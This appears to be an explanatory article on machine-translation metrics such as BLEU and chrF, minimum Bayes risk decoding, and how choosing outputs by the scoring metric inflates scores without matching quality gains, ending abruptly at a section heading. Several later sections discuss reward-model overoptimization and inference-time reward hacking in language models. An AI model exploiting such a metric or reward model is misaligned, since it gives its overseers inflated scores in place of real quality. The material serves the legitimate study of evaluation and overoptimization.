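# Choosing machine translations by the metric that scores them: when BLEU or chrF rises and quality does not

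## How translations are scored and how a system picks one

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. Nearly every sentence has several acceptable translations, and a modern system can produce hundreds of different ones for the same input. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score a system's output by comparing it with a reference (a translation that a person wrote). Some systems also use a metric while translating. They generate many versions of a sentence, estimate how each one would score, and output the version with the highest estimate. Scores on that metric then tend to go up, but the translations may not improve by as much.

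The best-known metric is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) found BLEU scores in 341 of 345 machine-translation papers from recent editions of two leading conferences. BLEU is a lexical metric, which counts words or characters that the output shares with the reference. Another lexical metric is chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015.

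### BLEU

BLEU works with n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The counts are "clipped": an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so an output that repeats "the" eight times gets credit for two if the reference contains two. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

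$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad p_n=\frac{m_n}{l_n},\qquad \text{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $m_n$ is the number of clipped matches, $l_n$ is the number of n-grams in the output, $c$ is the length of the output in words and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the brevity penalty, a system could get high precision by writing very little. Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

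Take the German sentence *Am Freitagmorgen trifft der Minister die Delegation*, with the reference "the minister will meet the delegation on Friday morning". Suppose a system has two candidates:

- a near-copy of the reference: "the minister will meet the delegates on Friday"
- a reordered version: "on Friday morning the minister meets the delegation"

| | Near-copy | Reordered version |
|---|---|---|
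| Matching single words | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Matching 2-grams | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching 3-grams | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Matching 4-grams | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

For the near-copy, the product of the four precisions is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. The output has eight words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-0.125}$, or 0.882, and BLEU is 52.5. The reordered version gets exactly 0 because one of its four precisions is 0. Yet most people who read German would pick the reordered version, because it is complete and the near-copy leaves out the word "morning".

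Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a whole test set, where this matters much less. Corpus BLEU adds up the matches and n-gram totals over all the sentences before dividing, and takes the geometric mean once. It also compares total lengths, so one overlong sentence can make up for a short one. In a test set with 20,000 4-grams and 4,000 matches, replacing the near-copy with the reordered version would lower 4-gram precision by a hundredth of a percentage point.

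Even at corpus level, a BLEU score depends on the settings used to compute it. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, took the output of a single system from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, which runs yearly competitions called shared tasks) and varied only how the text was split into words and punctuation. The German–English score changed by up to 1.8 points, more than many papers report as progress. Scoring an English–Finnish system against two references instead of one raised its score from 22.04 to 25.25. Post released a tool, sacreBLEU, that fixes these settings and prints them next to the score. Two BLEU scores are therefore comparable only when they were computed with the same settings.

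### BLEU for a single sentence

A system that picks among candidates has to score them one sentence at a time, and BLEU scores of 0 are common at that level. As Chen and Cherry (2014) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, a sentence without a matching 4-gram scores 0 no matter how many single words or word pairs match. The system can't use BLEU to choose between two candidates that both score 0.

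The usual repair is smoothing, a small adjustment to the counts. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, add 1 to both the matches and the total for every *n* above 1:

$$p_1=\frac{m_1}{l_1},\qquad p_n=\frac{m_n+1}{l_n+1}\quad\text{for } n=2,3,4$$

Single words keep their raw counts, so an output that shares no word with the reference still scores 0. This rule raises the reordered version from 0 to 35.5 and the near-copy, which had no zero counts, from 52.5 to 58.1. Another rule replaces the first zero count with ½, the next with ¼ and so on, and leaves the other counts unchanged. Under that rule, the reordered version scores 26.7 and the near-copy stays at 52.5. The near-copy ranks higher under both rules, but its lead is 23 points under the first and 26 under the second. With closer candidates, the order could differ between the two rules.

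Smoothed BLEU is a weak signal for choosing between two translations of the same sentence. Chen and Cherry tested seven smoothing formulas against human preferences between pairs of translations from WMT. For translation into English, the rank correlation was 0.165 without smoothing, 0.226 with the add-one rule and 0.236 with the best of the seven. On their definition of the correlation, 0.226 means that add-one BLEU ranked the two translations in the same order as the human judge in about 61 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 expected by chance.

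It is a much better guide to corpus BLEU. When Chen and Cherry used the seven formulas to tune a translation system's internal weights, the resulting Chinese–English systems (the ones with few weights) came within 0.3 points of one another on corpus BLEU in each test set. The match is still inexact, and smoothing is only part of the reason. Cavalin and colleagues work through a simplified BLEU with one n-gram length and no brevity penalty, and show that the corpus score is an average of the sentence scores weighted by sentence length:

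$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i l_i}=\sum_i \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}\cdot\frac{m_i}{l_i}$$

A plain average of sentence scores gives a five-word sentence the same weight as a fifty-word one. The brevity penalty also differs, because sentence-level BLEU applies it to each short sentence separately. So a system can pick the top-scoring candidate for each sentence and still miss the combination with the highest corpus BLEU. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) select with add-one sentence BLEU "as an approximation" and report corpus BLEU.

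### chrF

chrF applies the same idea to characters, with n-grams of 1 to 6 characters and, in the standard settings, no spaces. It uses recall as well as precision. Precision *P* is the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, and each is a plain average over the six lengths. The score combines them:

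$$\text{chrF}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\cdot R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and its usual value is 2. Popović (2016), in *CHRF deconstructed*, tried eleven values on WMT data. β = 2 gave the highest average correlation with human rankings, 0.370, but β = 3 (0.369) and β = 1 (0.365) were almost as high. The same formula applied to whole words reached 0.309 at its best setting.

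For example, if the reference is "she slept" and the output is "she sleeps", removing the spaces gives *sheslept* and *shesleeps*.

| Length of n-gram | Matches | In the output | In the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Averaging the six ratios gives *P* = 0.542 and *R* = 0.639, and with β = 2 the score is 61.7 on a scale of 100. A metric that counted whole words would match only "she". Matching characters gives partial credit to a word with a different ending, which is useful in languages such as Finnish or Czech, where a word takes many forms. If the two sentences swap roles, so that "she slept" is the output, the score falls to 55.9. The matches are the same, but the output is now the shorter text, and with β = 2 a missing character lowers the score more than a surplus one.

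Because chrF averages over the n-gram lengths instead of multiplying, a zero at one length lowers the score without reducing it to zero. A system can therefore apply chrF to single sentences unmodified. Corpus chrF still pools counts over all sentences before dividing, so the selection score and the evaluation score differ, though by less than with BLEU. The two metrics also use different scales, so a one-point gain in BLEU is not equivalent to a one-point gain in chrF. In an example from the sacrebleu documentation, one English–German output scores 20.8 BLEU and 52.0 chrF.

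### Learned metrics and quality estimation

A lexical metric gives no credit for a good synonym. Learned metrics, such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human quality ratings to predict a rating for a new translation. BLEURT takes the output and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. Learned metrics agree with human judges better than BLEU does, but their quality depends on their training data. Cavalin and colleagues point out that they cover at best a few hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Selection adds another difficulty, because a large set of candidates contains translations far worse than any a finished system would output. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues explain that the training data for one version of BLEURT included random sentence pairs, partly to help it score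 such translations more accurately.

Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. Some learned metrics can work with or without a reference. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), for instance, runs the metric xCOMET-XXL on only the source and the translation to mark the words where the translation goes wrong. QE suits selection because a system has no human reference to compare with when it translates.

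### Human evaluation

All of these metrics stand in for human judgement. The most detailed human evaluation method in wide use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators, usually professional translators, mark errors and record the category and severity of each. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that most later work uses: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or short passage), so a segment scores between 0 and 25, and lower is better. Under this scheme, the near-copy in the German example would probably score 5 for the missing "morning", while the reordered version might well score 0.

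Scalar ratings take less work because the rater gives the whole segment one number, from 0 to 6 in the Scalar Quality Metric or from 0 to 100 in direct assessment, which was WMT's official method for years. The results depend a good deal on who does the rating. For Chinese–English in 2020, WMT's crowd workers placed a human translation last of the nine entries they rated. When Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators annotate the outputs with MQM, the two human translations came first and second, with 3.43 and 3.62 error points against 5.03 for the best machine. MQM annotators also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which is still better than for scalar ratings.

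Error span annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two. The annotator marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested it on 13 English–German translations, one of them human, that WMT had already evaluated with MQM. ESA put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as the original MQM campaign, the same share as a new round of MQM with other annotators. But the original MQM annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones 0.53, so MQM scores are comparable only within one campaign. WMT has since adopted ESA, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) uses ratings that professional translators made with it for the 2024 shared task.

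### From one translation to a pool of candidates

A neural translation system produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source sentence and the output so far. Greedy search always takes the most probable token and never goes back, so a good first word can lead to an awkward sentence. Beam search extends several partial translations at each step and keeps the most probable ones. The number it keeps, called the beam width, is typically 4 or 5. Neither method is certain to find the most probable sentence, but beam search usually gets close. Most experiments on selection use one of the two as the baseline.

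The most probable sentence is often bland or literal. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues cite a German report that an outbreak had come *mit Ansage*, meaning people could see it coming. Beam search produced "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "predictably", to which the model assigned −18.1. If these are natural logarithms, the human translation was roughly four million times less probable.

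A system picks its output from a candidate pool, a set of translations of one source sentence. It can fill the pool with the runners-up from a beam search, though these tend to differ by a word or two. Or it can sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities and starting again for each new translation. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence and kept the duplicates, so a translation to which the model assigns a high probability appears several times.

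The system then scores the candidates with a utility function, a sentence-level metric such as smoothed BLEU, chrF or BLEURT. Most of these require a reference, which the system doesn't have. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses other sampled translations as pseudo-references and picks the candidate with the highest average utility against them. A QE metric can score the candidates directly, without a reference.

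### Matched selection and inflation

Matched selection means picking outputs with the same metric that will later evaluate them, or with a sentence-level version of it. A system that selects by add-one BLEU and reports corpus BLEU is doing matched selection, even though add-one BLEU is smoothed. If its pseudo-references are worded like the reference in the German example, it will output the near-copy, which lacks "morning", and its BLEU score will be higher as a result.

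Inflation occurs when a metric rises but human-judged quality improves less than that rise would normally indicate. For example, suppose a gain of two BLEU points between ordinary systems usually goes with a certain drop in MQM errors. If a two-point gain from matched selection goes with only half that drop, the score is inflated even though the translations improved. Quality can also stay the same or fall when a score is inflated.

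A candidate gains BLEU when it shares more n-grams with the reference. It can do so by correcting a mistake or by replacing one acceptable phrase with another that the reference happens to use, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Lin and Och provide an early measure of how far BLEU can diverge from quality. They ranked human translations among lists of 1,024 machine candidates for 872 Chinese sentences, assuming that the human ones were usually better. Add-one BLEU ranked the human translation 237th on average, so a system selecting on that score would have taken more than two hundred machine outputs before it.

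*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* later reported the same pattern for a neural system, without any selection. Beam search scored higher on BLEU than a second human translation, by 2.8 points for English–German and 3.6 for German–English. Professional translators counted about five times as many error points in the machine's German as in the human's (2.03 against 0.39), but slightly fewer in its English (0.35 against 0.45). Distinguishing a better translation from a better fit to the metric requires human ratings or, if there are none, a held-out metric, meaning one that was not used to choose the outputs.

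## Choosing by expected score, and why the score can outrun quality

MBR decoding has no human reference to score against, so it averages each candidate translation's score over what the reference might be. The idea comes from decision theory, where the usual rule under uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected benefit.

### Deriving the selection rule

Let *x* be the source sentence, *h* a candidate from the pool $\mathcal{H}$, and $u(h,r)$ the utility of *h* when the reference is *r*. Different translators would write different references, so let $P_{\text{human}}(r\mid x)$ be the probability that a translator writes *r*. The best choice is the candidate with the highest utility averaged over all those possible references:

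$$h^{\text{best}}=\underset{h\in\mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{r}P_{\text{human}}(r\mid x)\,u(h,r)$$

Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$. But the translation model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, and it learned those probabilities from human translations. MBR decoding therefore puts the model's distribution in place of the human one:

$$h^{\text{model}}=\underset{h\in\mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{y}P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\,u(h,y)$$

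This sum runs over every sentence the model could produce, which is far too many to compute. The last step replaces it with a plain average over *N* translations $y_1,\dots,y_N$ sampled from the model, the pseudo-references:

$$h^{\text{MBR}}=\underset{h\in\mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(h,y_i)$$

Older systems took their pseudo-references from beam search. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) proposed sampling them instead. Translations appear in the sample in proportion to their probability, so the average needs no weights and is correct in expectation for any *N*. Its random error is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

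Searching for the most probable translation is a special case of this rule, in which the utility is 1 when the candidate matches the reference word for word and 0 otherwise. Every term in the second formula is then zero except the one where *y* equals *h*, which leaves $P_{\text{model}}(h\mid x)$, so the candidate with the highest expected utility is the most probable one. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that exact match is a questionable utility for translation because it gives no credit to a paraphrase. It also bases the choice on very little of the model's probability. In their 2020 experiments, 1,000 samples covered on average between 16% and 58% of that probability, depending on the language pair, even for text similar to the training data.

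When the utility gives partial credit, similar translations raise one another's scores. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne, who brought MBR to machine translation in the early 2000s, described the result as a consensus translation. Choosing the consensus protects against some bad outputs. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) corrupted their training data by adding untranslated copies of source sentences. When about a tenth of the examples were copies, beam search left around half of the test sentences untranslated. MBR decoding left fewer than a tenth untranslated, because a copy shares few words with the other samples and so gets a low average score.

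The protection takes a lot of computation. If the same *N* samples serve as candidates and as pseudo-references, the system has to compute the utility $N^2$ times per sentence, which is 16,384 times for 128 samples and a million times for 1,000. The two sets can differ, though. Eikema and Aziz compared 405 candidates with one another, which took 164,025 computations. Comparing 1,005 candidates with only 100 pseudo-references took 100,500 and gave higher scores. A QE metric needs only *N* computations per sentence.

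### A worked example

A system might sample five translations of the earlier German sentence about the outbreak, *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*. The translations here are invented, except that the first has the wording that beam search produced. Four translate *mit Ansage* literally, and the fifth conveys its meaning.

The utility here is an F-score on single words, which is twice the number of words two translations share, divided by their combined word count. Candidates 1 and 2 share five words and have eleven in total, so they score 10/11, or 0.91.

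| Candidate | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the outbreak came with announcement | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.44 | **0.78** |
| 2. the outbreak came with an announcement | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 3. the outbreak had come with announcement | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4. the outbreak arrived with announcement | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
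| 5. the outbreak was predictable | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Candidate 1 scores highest, and the only correct translation comes last. Leaving out each candidate's perfect score against itself wouldn't change the order, since all five would lose the same amount. Candidate 5 would overtake candidate 1 only if the system sampled it four times.

Adding correct translations to the pool doesn't necessarily help. If we add "the outbreak occurred predictably", "the outbreak happened on cue" and "the outbreak surprised nobody", half of the pool has the right meaning, but candidate 1 still wins, with 0.65 against 0.52 for the best correct translation. This is because the literal versions share most of their words, while the correct ones share only "the outbreak". A lexical utility measures overlap in wording, so a mistake that the model words consistently can outscore a correct translation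 whose wording varies.

Real systems show the same preference. Müller and Sennrich found that MBR decoding with lexical utilities still overuses common words, though less than beam search does. They attribute this to rare words appearing in few samples and so adding little overlap. Freitag and colleagues found that English–German translations selected by sentence BLEU had an average log-probability of −11.2, almost the same as beam search's −11.5. Selecting with a version of BLEURT instead gave −24.4.

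### Two gaps between the estimate and quality

In the data of Freitag and colleagues, the two human translations of this sentence are "The outbreak occurred predictably" and "the outbreak happened on cue". With these as references for the original pool, candidate 1 scores 0.44 and 0.40, well below its estimate of 0.78, and candidate 5 scores 0.50 and 0.44. Both candidates match only "the outbreak", so candidate 5 scores higher only because it is one word shorter.

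The difference between the score a system expects and the score it gets from a human reference can be called the estimation gap. Part of it is chance, because the pseudo-references are a small sample. The rest arises because the model words things differently from human translators. Choosing the translation with the highest expected score widens the gap. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate, that estimate is too high on average. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

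In translation, the estimate can also be too low. Freitag and colleagues' MBR output had an estimated BLEURT score of 0.739 but scored 0.790 against human references, presumably because many of the pseudo-references were poor translations. Poor pseudo-references lower every candidate's estimate, so they affect the choice less than errors that favour one candidate over another.

The estimation gap can't inflate a published score, because that score comes from a human reference. It only reduces how much of the possible gain the system captures. Inflation comes from the quality gap, the difference between a candidate's actual metric score and its quality. If the reference had been the passable translation "the outbreak came with warning", candidate 1 would have scored 0.80 and candidate 5 would have scored 0.44, even though candidate 5 is the better translation. Freitag and colleagues list three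 pitfalls for MBR decoding. Two of them, a poor model and a utility that is inaccurate on poor references, belong to the estimation gap. The third, a utility that is inaccurate on unusual candidates, belongs to the quality gap.

### How much of the gain is real

A small statistical model shows how large the quality gap can get. Suppose the utility of a candidate is its quality plus an error:

$$U=Q+E$$

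Suppose both parts are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero over the pool. To isolate the quality gap, suppose also that the system selects on the actual metric score, with no estimation error. The correlation between quality and utility is $r=\sigma_Q/\sigma_U$, where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_U$ are their standard deviations.

The system draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest *U*. On average, the highest of *n* normal values lies $m(n)$ standard deviations above the mean. $m(n)$ has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it: 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. For 128 candidates it is about 2.6. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000. Going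 from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain.

How much of that gain is quality? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the identity that answers this. If a candidate's utility is *u*, its expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,u=r^2u$$

The winner's average utility is $m(n)\,\sigma_U$. Substituting this for *u* gives an expected quality of $r^2 m(n)\,\sigma_U$, so a fraction $r^2$ of the gain in metric points is a gain in quality. Since $\sigma_Q=r\,\sigma_U$, the expected quality also equals $r\,m(n)\,\sigma_Q$. Selection therefore raises utility by $m(n)$ standard deviations of utility, but raises quality by only $r\,m(n)$ standard deviations of quality.

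The table shows the result for 128 candidates. The last two columns are based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points for metric scores within a pool, which makes the metric rise by about 26 points.

| Correlation *r* | Metric gain (standard deviations) | Quality gain (standard deviations) | Points from quality | Points from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 21.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
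| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 23.6 |

The metric gain is the same in every row, so its size gives no clue to *r*.

This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary comparison of two systems, where nobody has selected the outputs by the metric. If one system improves because it has more training data, the metric is as likely to underrate its translations as to overrate them. These errors cancel out over a few thousand sentences, so a one-point rise in the score corresponds to a one-point rise in quality. After selection with *r* = 0.5, the same rise corresponds to a quarter of a point. A larger test set doesn't fix this, because selection favors translations that the metric overrates, so the errors don't cancel out.

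Chen and Cherry's result for smoothed sentence BLEU gives a rough idea of a realistic *r*. Their metric agreed with the human judge on about 61 pairs out of 100, which for normally distributed scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Selection from 128 candidates would then raise quality by 0.9 standard deviations, and an eighth of the metric gain would be real. The correlation with true quality is probably higher, because human judges are inconsistent. But Chen and Cherry's pairs came from different systems, and samples from a single model may be harder to tell apart, which would lower the correlation.

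The model also measures gains from the average sample. Published experiments usually measure them from beam search, which is a much better starting point. In Freitag and colleagues' pools of 1,000, the beam-search output had a median rank of 181 by BLEURT. Gains over beam search, in both the metric and quality, will therefore be smaller than those in the table.

### A second metric with the same error

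An obvious check is to evaluate the output with a held-out metric. Whether it works depends on what the two metrics have in common. Split the error of the selecting metric into a part *S* that a second metric *V* shares and a part *E* that it doesn't. The second metric also has an error *F* of its own:

$$U=Q+S+E,\qquad V=Q+S+F$$

If all the parts are independent and normal, choosing the highest *U* among *n* candidates has these average effects:

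$$\text{gain in }V=\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_U}\,m(n),\qquad \text{gain in }Q=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_U}\,m(n)$$

The error *F* drops out because it had no influence on the choice, but the shared error remains. For example, let quality and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and let *E* have a variance of 2. With 128 candidates, the selecting metric rises by 5.2 points, the second metric by 2.6 and quality by 1.3. The second metric's rise is half the first's, so it could easily be mistaken for an accurate correction, but it is still twice the real gain. Adding a third and a fourth metric with the same shared error wouldn't help, because they would show the same inflated gain of 2.6 points.

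If the two metrics shared no error, the second would measure the quality gain exactly. It can understate the gain if its errors run opposite to those of the selecting metric. Selecting by BLEURT, for instance, often favors unusual wordings that match fewer words in the reference. BLEU can then fall while the translations improve, so a drop on a held-out metric doesn't prove that selection made them worse.

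Metrics that work alike are likely to share errors. Eikema and Aziz (2021) selected translations with BEER, a trained metric without a neural network, and used BLEU to check for overfitting. BLEU rose about as fast as BEER, and they saw no sign of overfitting. But Freitag and colleagues class BEER with the overlap metrics, so BLEU might well have risen even if part of the gain was a better match in wording. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a 2021 blog post from Machine Translation Weekly, describes translations selected by chrF that did well on chrF and BLEU but less well on COMET. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared learned metrics with human ratings and found that these metrics can share errors too.

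### Goodhart's law

Inflation is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

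- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high values of the measure also chooses high noise.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to unusual cases, where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A competition that ranks translation systems by BLEU, for example, gives its entrants a reason to select by BLEU.

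The model above is purely regressional. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this variant with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, but they will probably be better than average. Quality in the model likewise keeps rising with *n* whenever *r* is positive, though more slowly than the metric, so a regressional error can exaggerate a gain but can't turn it into a loss.

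Losses do occur, however. Gao and colleagues measured them for language models that answer questions and follow instructions. There the selecting metric is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answer people prefer, and picking its favourite among *n* answers is like selecting a translation with a QE metric. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for true quality, and smaller ones trained on its judgements did the selecting. The score on the large model first rose with *n* and then fell, following the curve

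$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the outputs away from ordinary samples. It is 1.96 for 128 candidates and 3.16 for 60,000, the largest number tested. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and regressional error lowers α. The paper attributes β, which bends the curve down, mainly to extremal error. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, so a better metric, with a smaller β, allows a larger pool before the score starts to fall.

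One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the selecting model chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large model's score for the chosen answer fell from 0.48 to −0.34, but with 30,000 candidates it was back up to 0.55. Average scores follow the curve closely, but scores for single questions don't.

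Freitag and colleagues saw a similar failure in translation when they used a version of COMET-QE, a QE metric, to pick from 1,000 samples. The COMET-QE score rose from 10.9 for beam search to 12.8, but professional translators' ratings fell from 4.47 to 3.44 on a scale of 0 to 6. Some of the chosen sentences were unrelated to the source. A QE metric scores each candidate separately, so it lacks MBR's protection against outliers.

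### Where the normal model fails

The normal model can't produce such a fall, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong in these cases. Four of the assumptions are doubtful for translation.

A normal distribution of quality has no upper limit, but a translation can't have fewer than zero errors. Suppose 20 of 128 candidates are flawless. The metric will still rank them, and if its scoring errors are normally distributed, the top scorer's expected error is 1.9 standard deviations above the average for those 20. That part of the metric gain reflects no improvement in quality. For easy sentences, where most candidates are good, this could be true of nearly the whole gain.

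Metric errors systematically favour some translations over others, for example by length. Müller and Sennrich measured the length of German–French translations selected from 100 samples. The references averaged 20.2 tokens, while the translations averaged 19.6 when selected by a smoothed BLEU, 20.9 by chrF with β = 2, and 18.0 by chrF with β = 0.5, which favours precision. Errors independent of the text's properties would not cause these shifts in length.

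Extreme errors in a metric may be more common than they would be under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection that accepts only candidates above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its extremes are rare enough, expected quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are not very rare, and quality doesn't, expected quality falls back to the average for all candidates, because an enormous score is then almost always due to an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is merely useless or harmful. BLEU and chrF can't exceed 100, so these limiting results don't apply to them exactly. In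 practice, the worry is that a pool will contain a few badly overrated candidates, since only one of them needs to outscore the better translations to be chosen.

Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Their favourable result depends on errors being independent of quality, which they say is probably not the case in practice.

When the model puts most of its probability on a few translations, many of the *n* samples are identical, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than *n*. Selection has more room to raise the score on hard sentences, where the probability is more spread out and nearly all the samples differ. The metric may also be less reliable on those sentences. A single *r* for a whole test set doesn't show these differences between easy and hard sentences.

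A larger pool can therefore help, do nothing or do harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that, under fairly general conditions, true quality in best-of-*n* selection either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best pool size. Finding that size requires some measurements of true quality, because the score on the selecting metric keeps rising past it.

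### What each check can detect

The selected translation's score is too high because the system chose it partly for the error in that score. Every check on selected output relies on measuring the translation again with an error that had no influence on the choice, which makes the new score right on average. If the new measurement repeats part of the old error, the check cannot detect that part.

| Check | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
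|---|---|---|
| Fresh human reference, same metric | A lucky match with the wording used for selection | The metric's general preferences, such as common words or a certain length |
| Held-out metric | Preferences peculiar to the selecting metric | Preferences that both metrics share |
| Human raters | Errors of the metrics that raters don't share | Mistakes that raters overlook, and chance in a small sample |

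A fresh reference matters most when a human reference was used to select the translations. Freitag and colleagues selected translations this way in an experiment, and the selected translations scored lower against a second translator's reference than against the one used to select them. Normal MBR decoding doesn't use a human reference, so the ordinary test reference is already fresh. A fresh reference removes the estimation gap but leaves most of the quality gap. If common wording raises BLEU against one reference, it will probably do so against another.

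A metric that wasn't used for selection can reveal part of the gap between score and quality. The most informative one works differently from the metric used for selection and still matches human judgments well. These two requirements often conflict, because the metrics that best match human judgments tend to be neural networks trained on similar ratings.

Only human raters can measure quality without relying on a metric. If they had no part in the selection, their inconsistency does little harm because it averages out over enough sentences. Systematic oversights are more serious, because a metric trained on the ratings can learn not to penalise errors that raters tend to miss, and selection by that metric can then favour translations that contain them. Gao and colleagues mention a related limit of their experiment, which doesn't capture labellers choosing answers that only appear to be what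 they wanted. Comparing each translation carefully with its source, as professional translators do in an MQM evaluation, makes such oversights less likely.

Any of these checks loses its value once developers use it to choose between systems. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings, evaluates each with a held-out metric and reports the highest score. If the errors of the ten scores are independent, the reported score will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average. The 1.54 is $m(10)$, applied here to whole systems instead of candidate translations.

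## 2002 to 2015: statistical systems tuned and decoded for BLEU

Until neural networks replaced them in the mid-2010s, most research systems for translation were statistical. They extracted short phrase translations from millions of translated sentences and pieced new translations together from these phrases. To choose among the possible results, a typical system scored each candidate *h* for a source sentence *x* with a weighted sum of features:

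$$\text{score}(h)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m f_m(h,x)$$

The features might include the log-probability of the phrase translations, the log-probability of the output as ordinary English, and the number of words. The weights $\lambda_m$ set how much each feature counts. At first, developers chose the weights that maximized the probability of human translations. This method does not depend on how the output is later evaluated.

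### Tuning the weights to the metric

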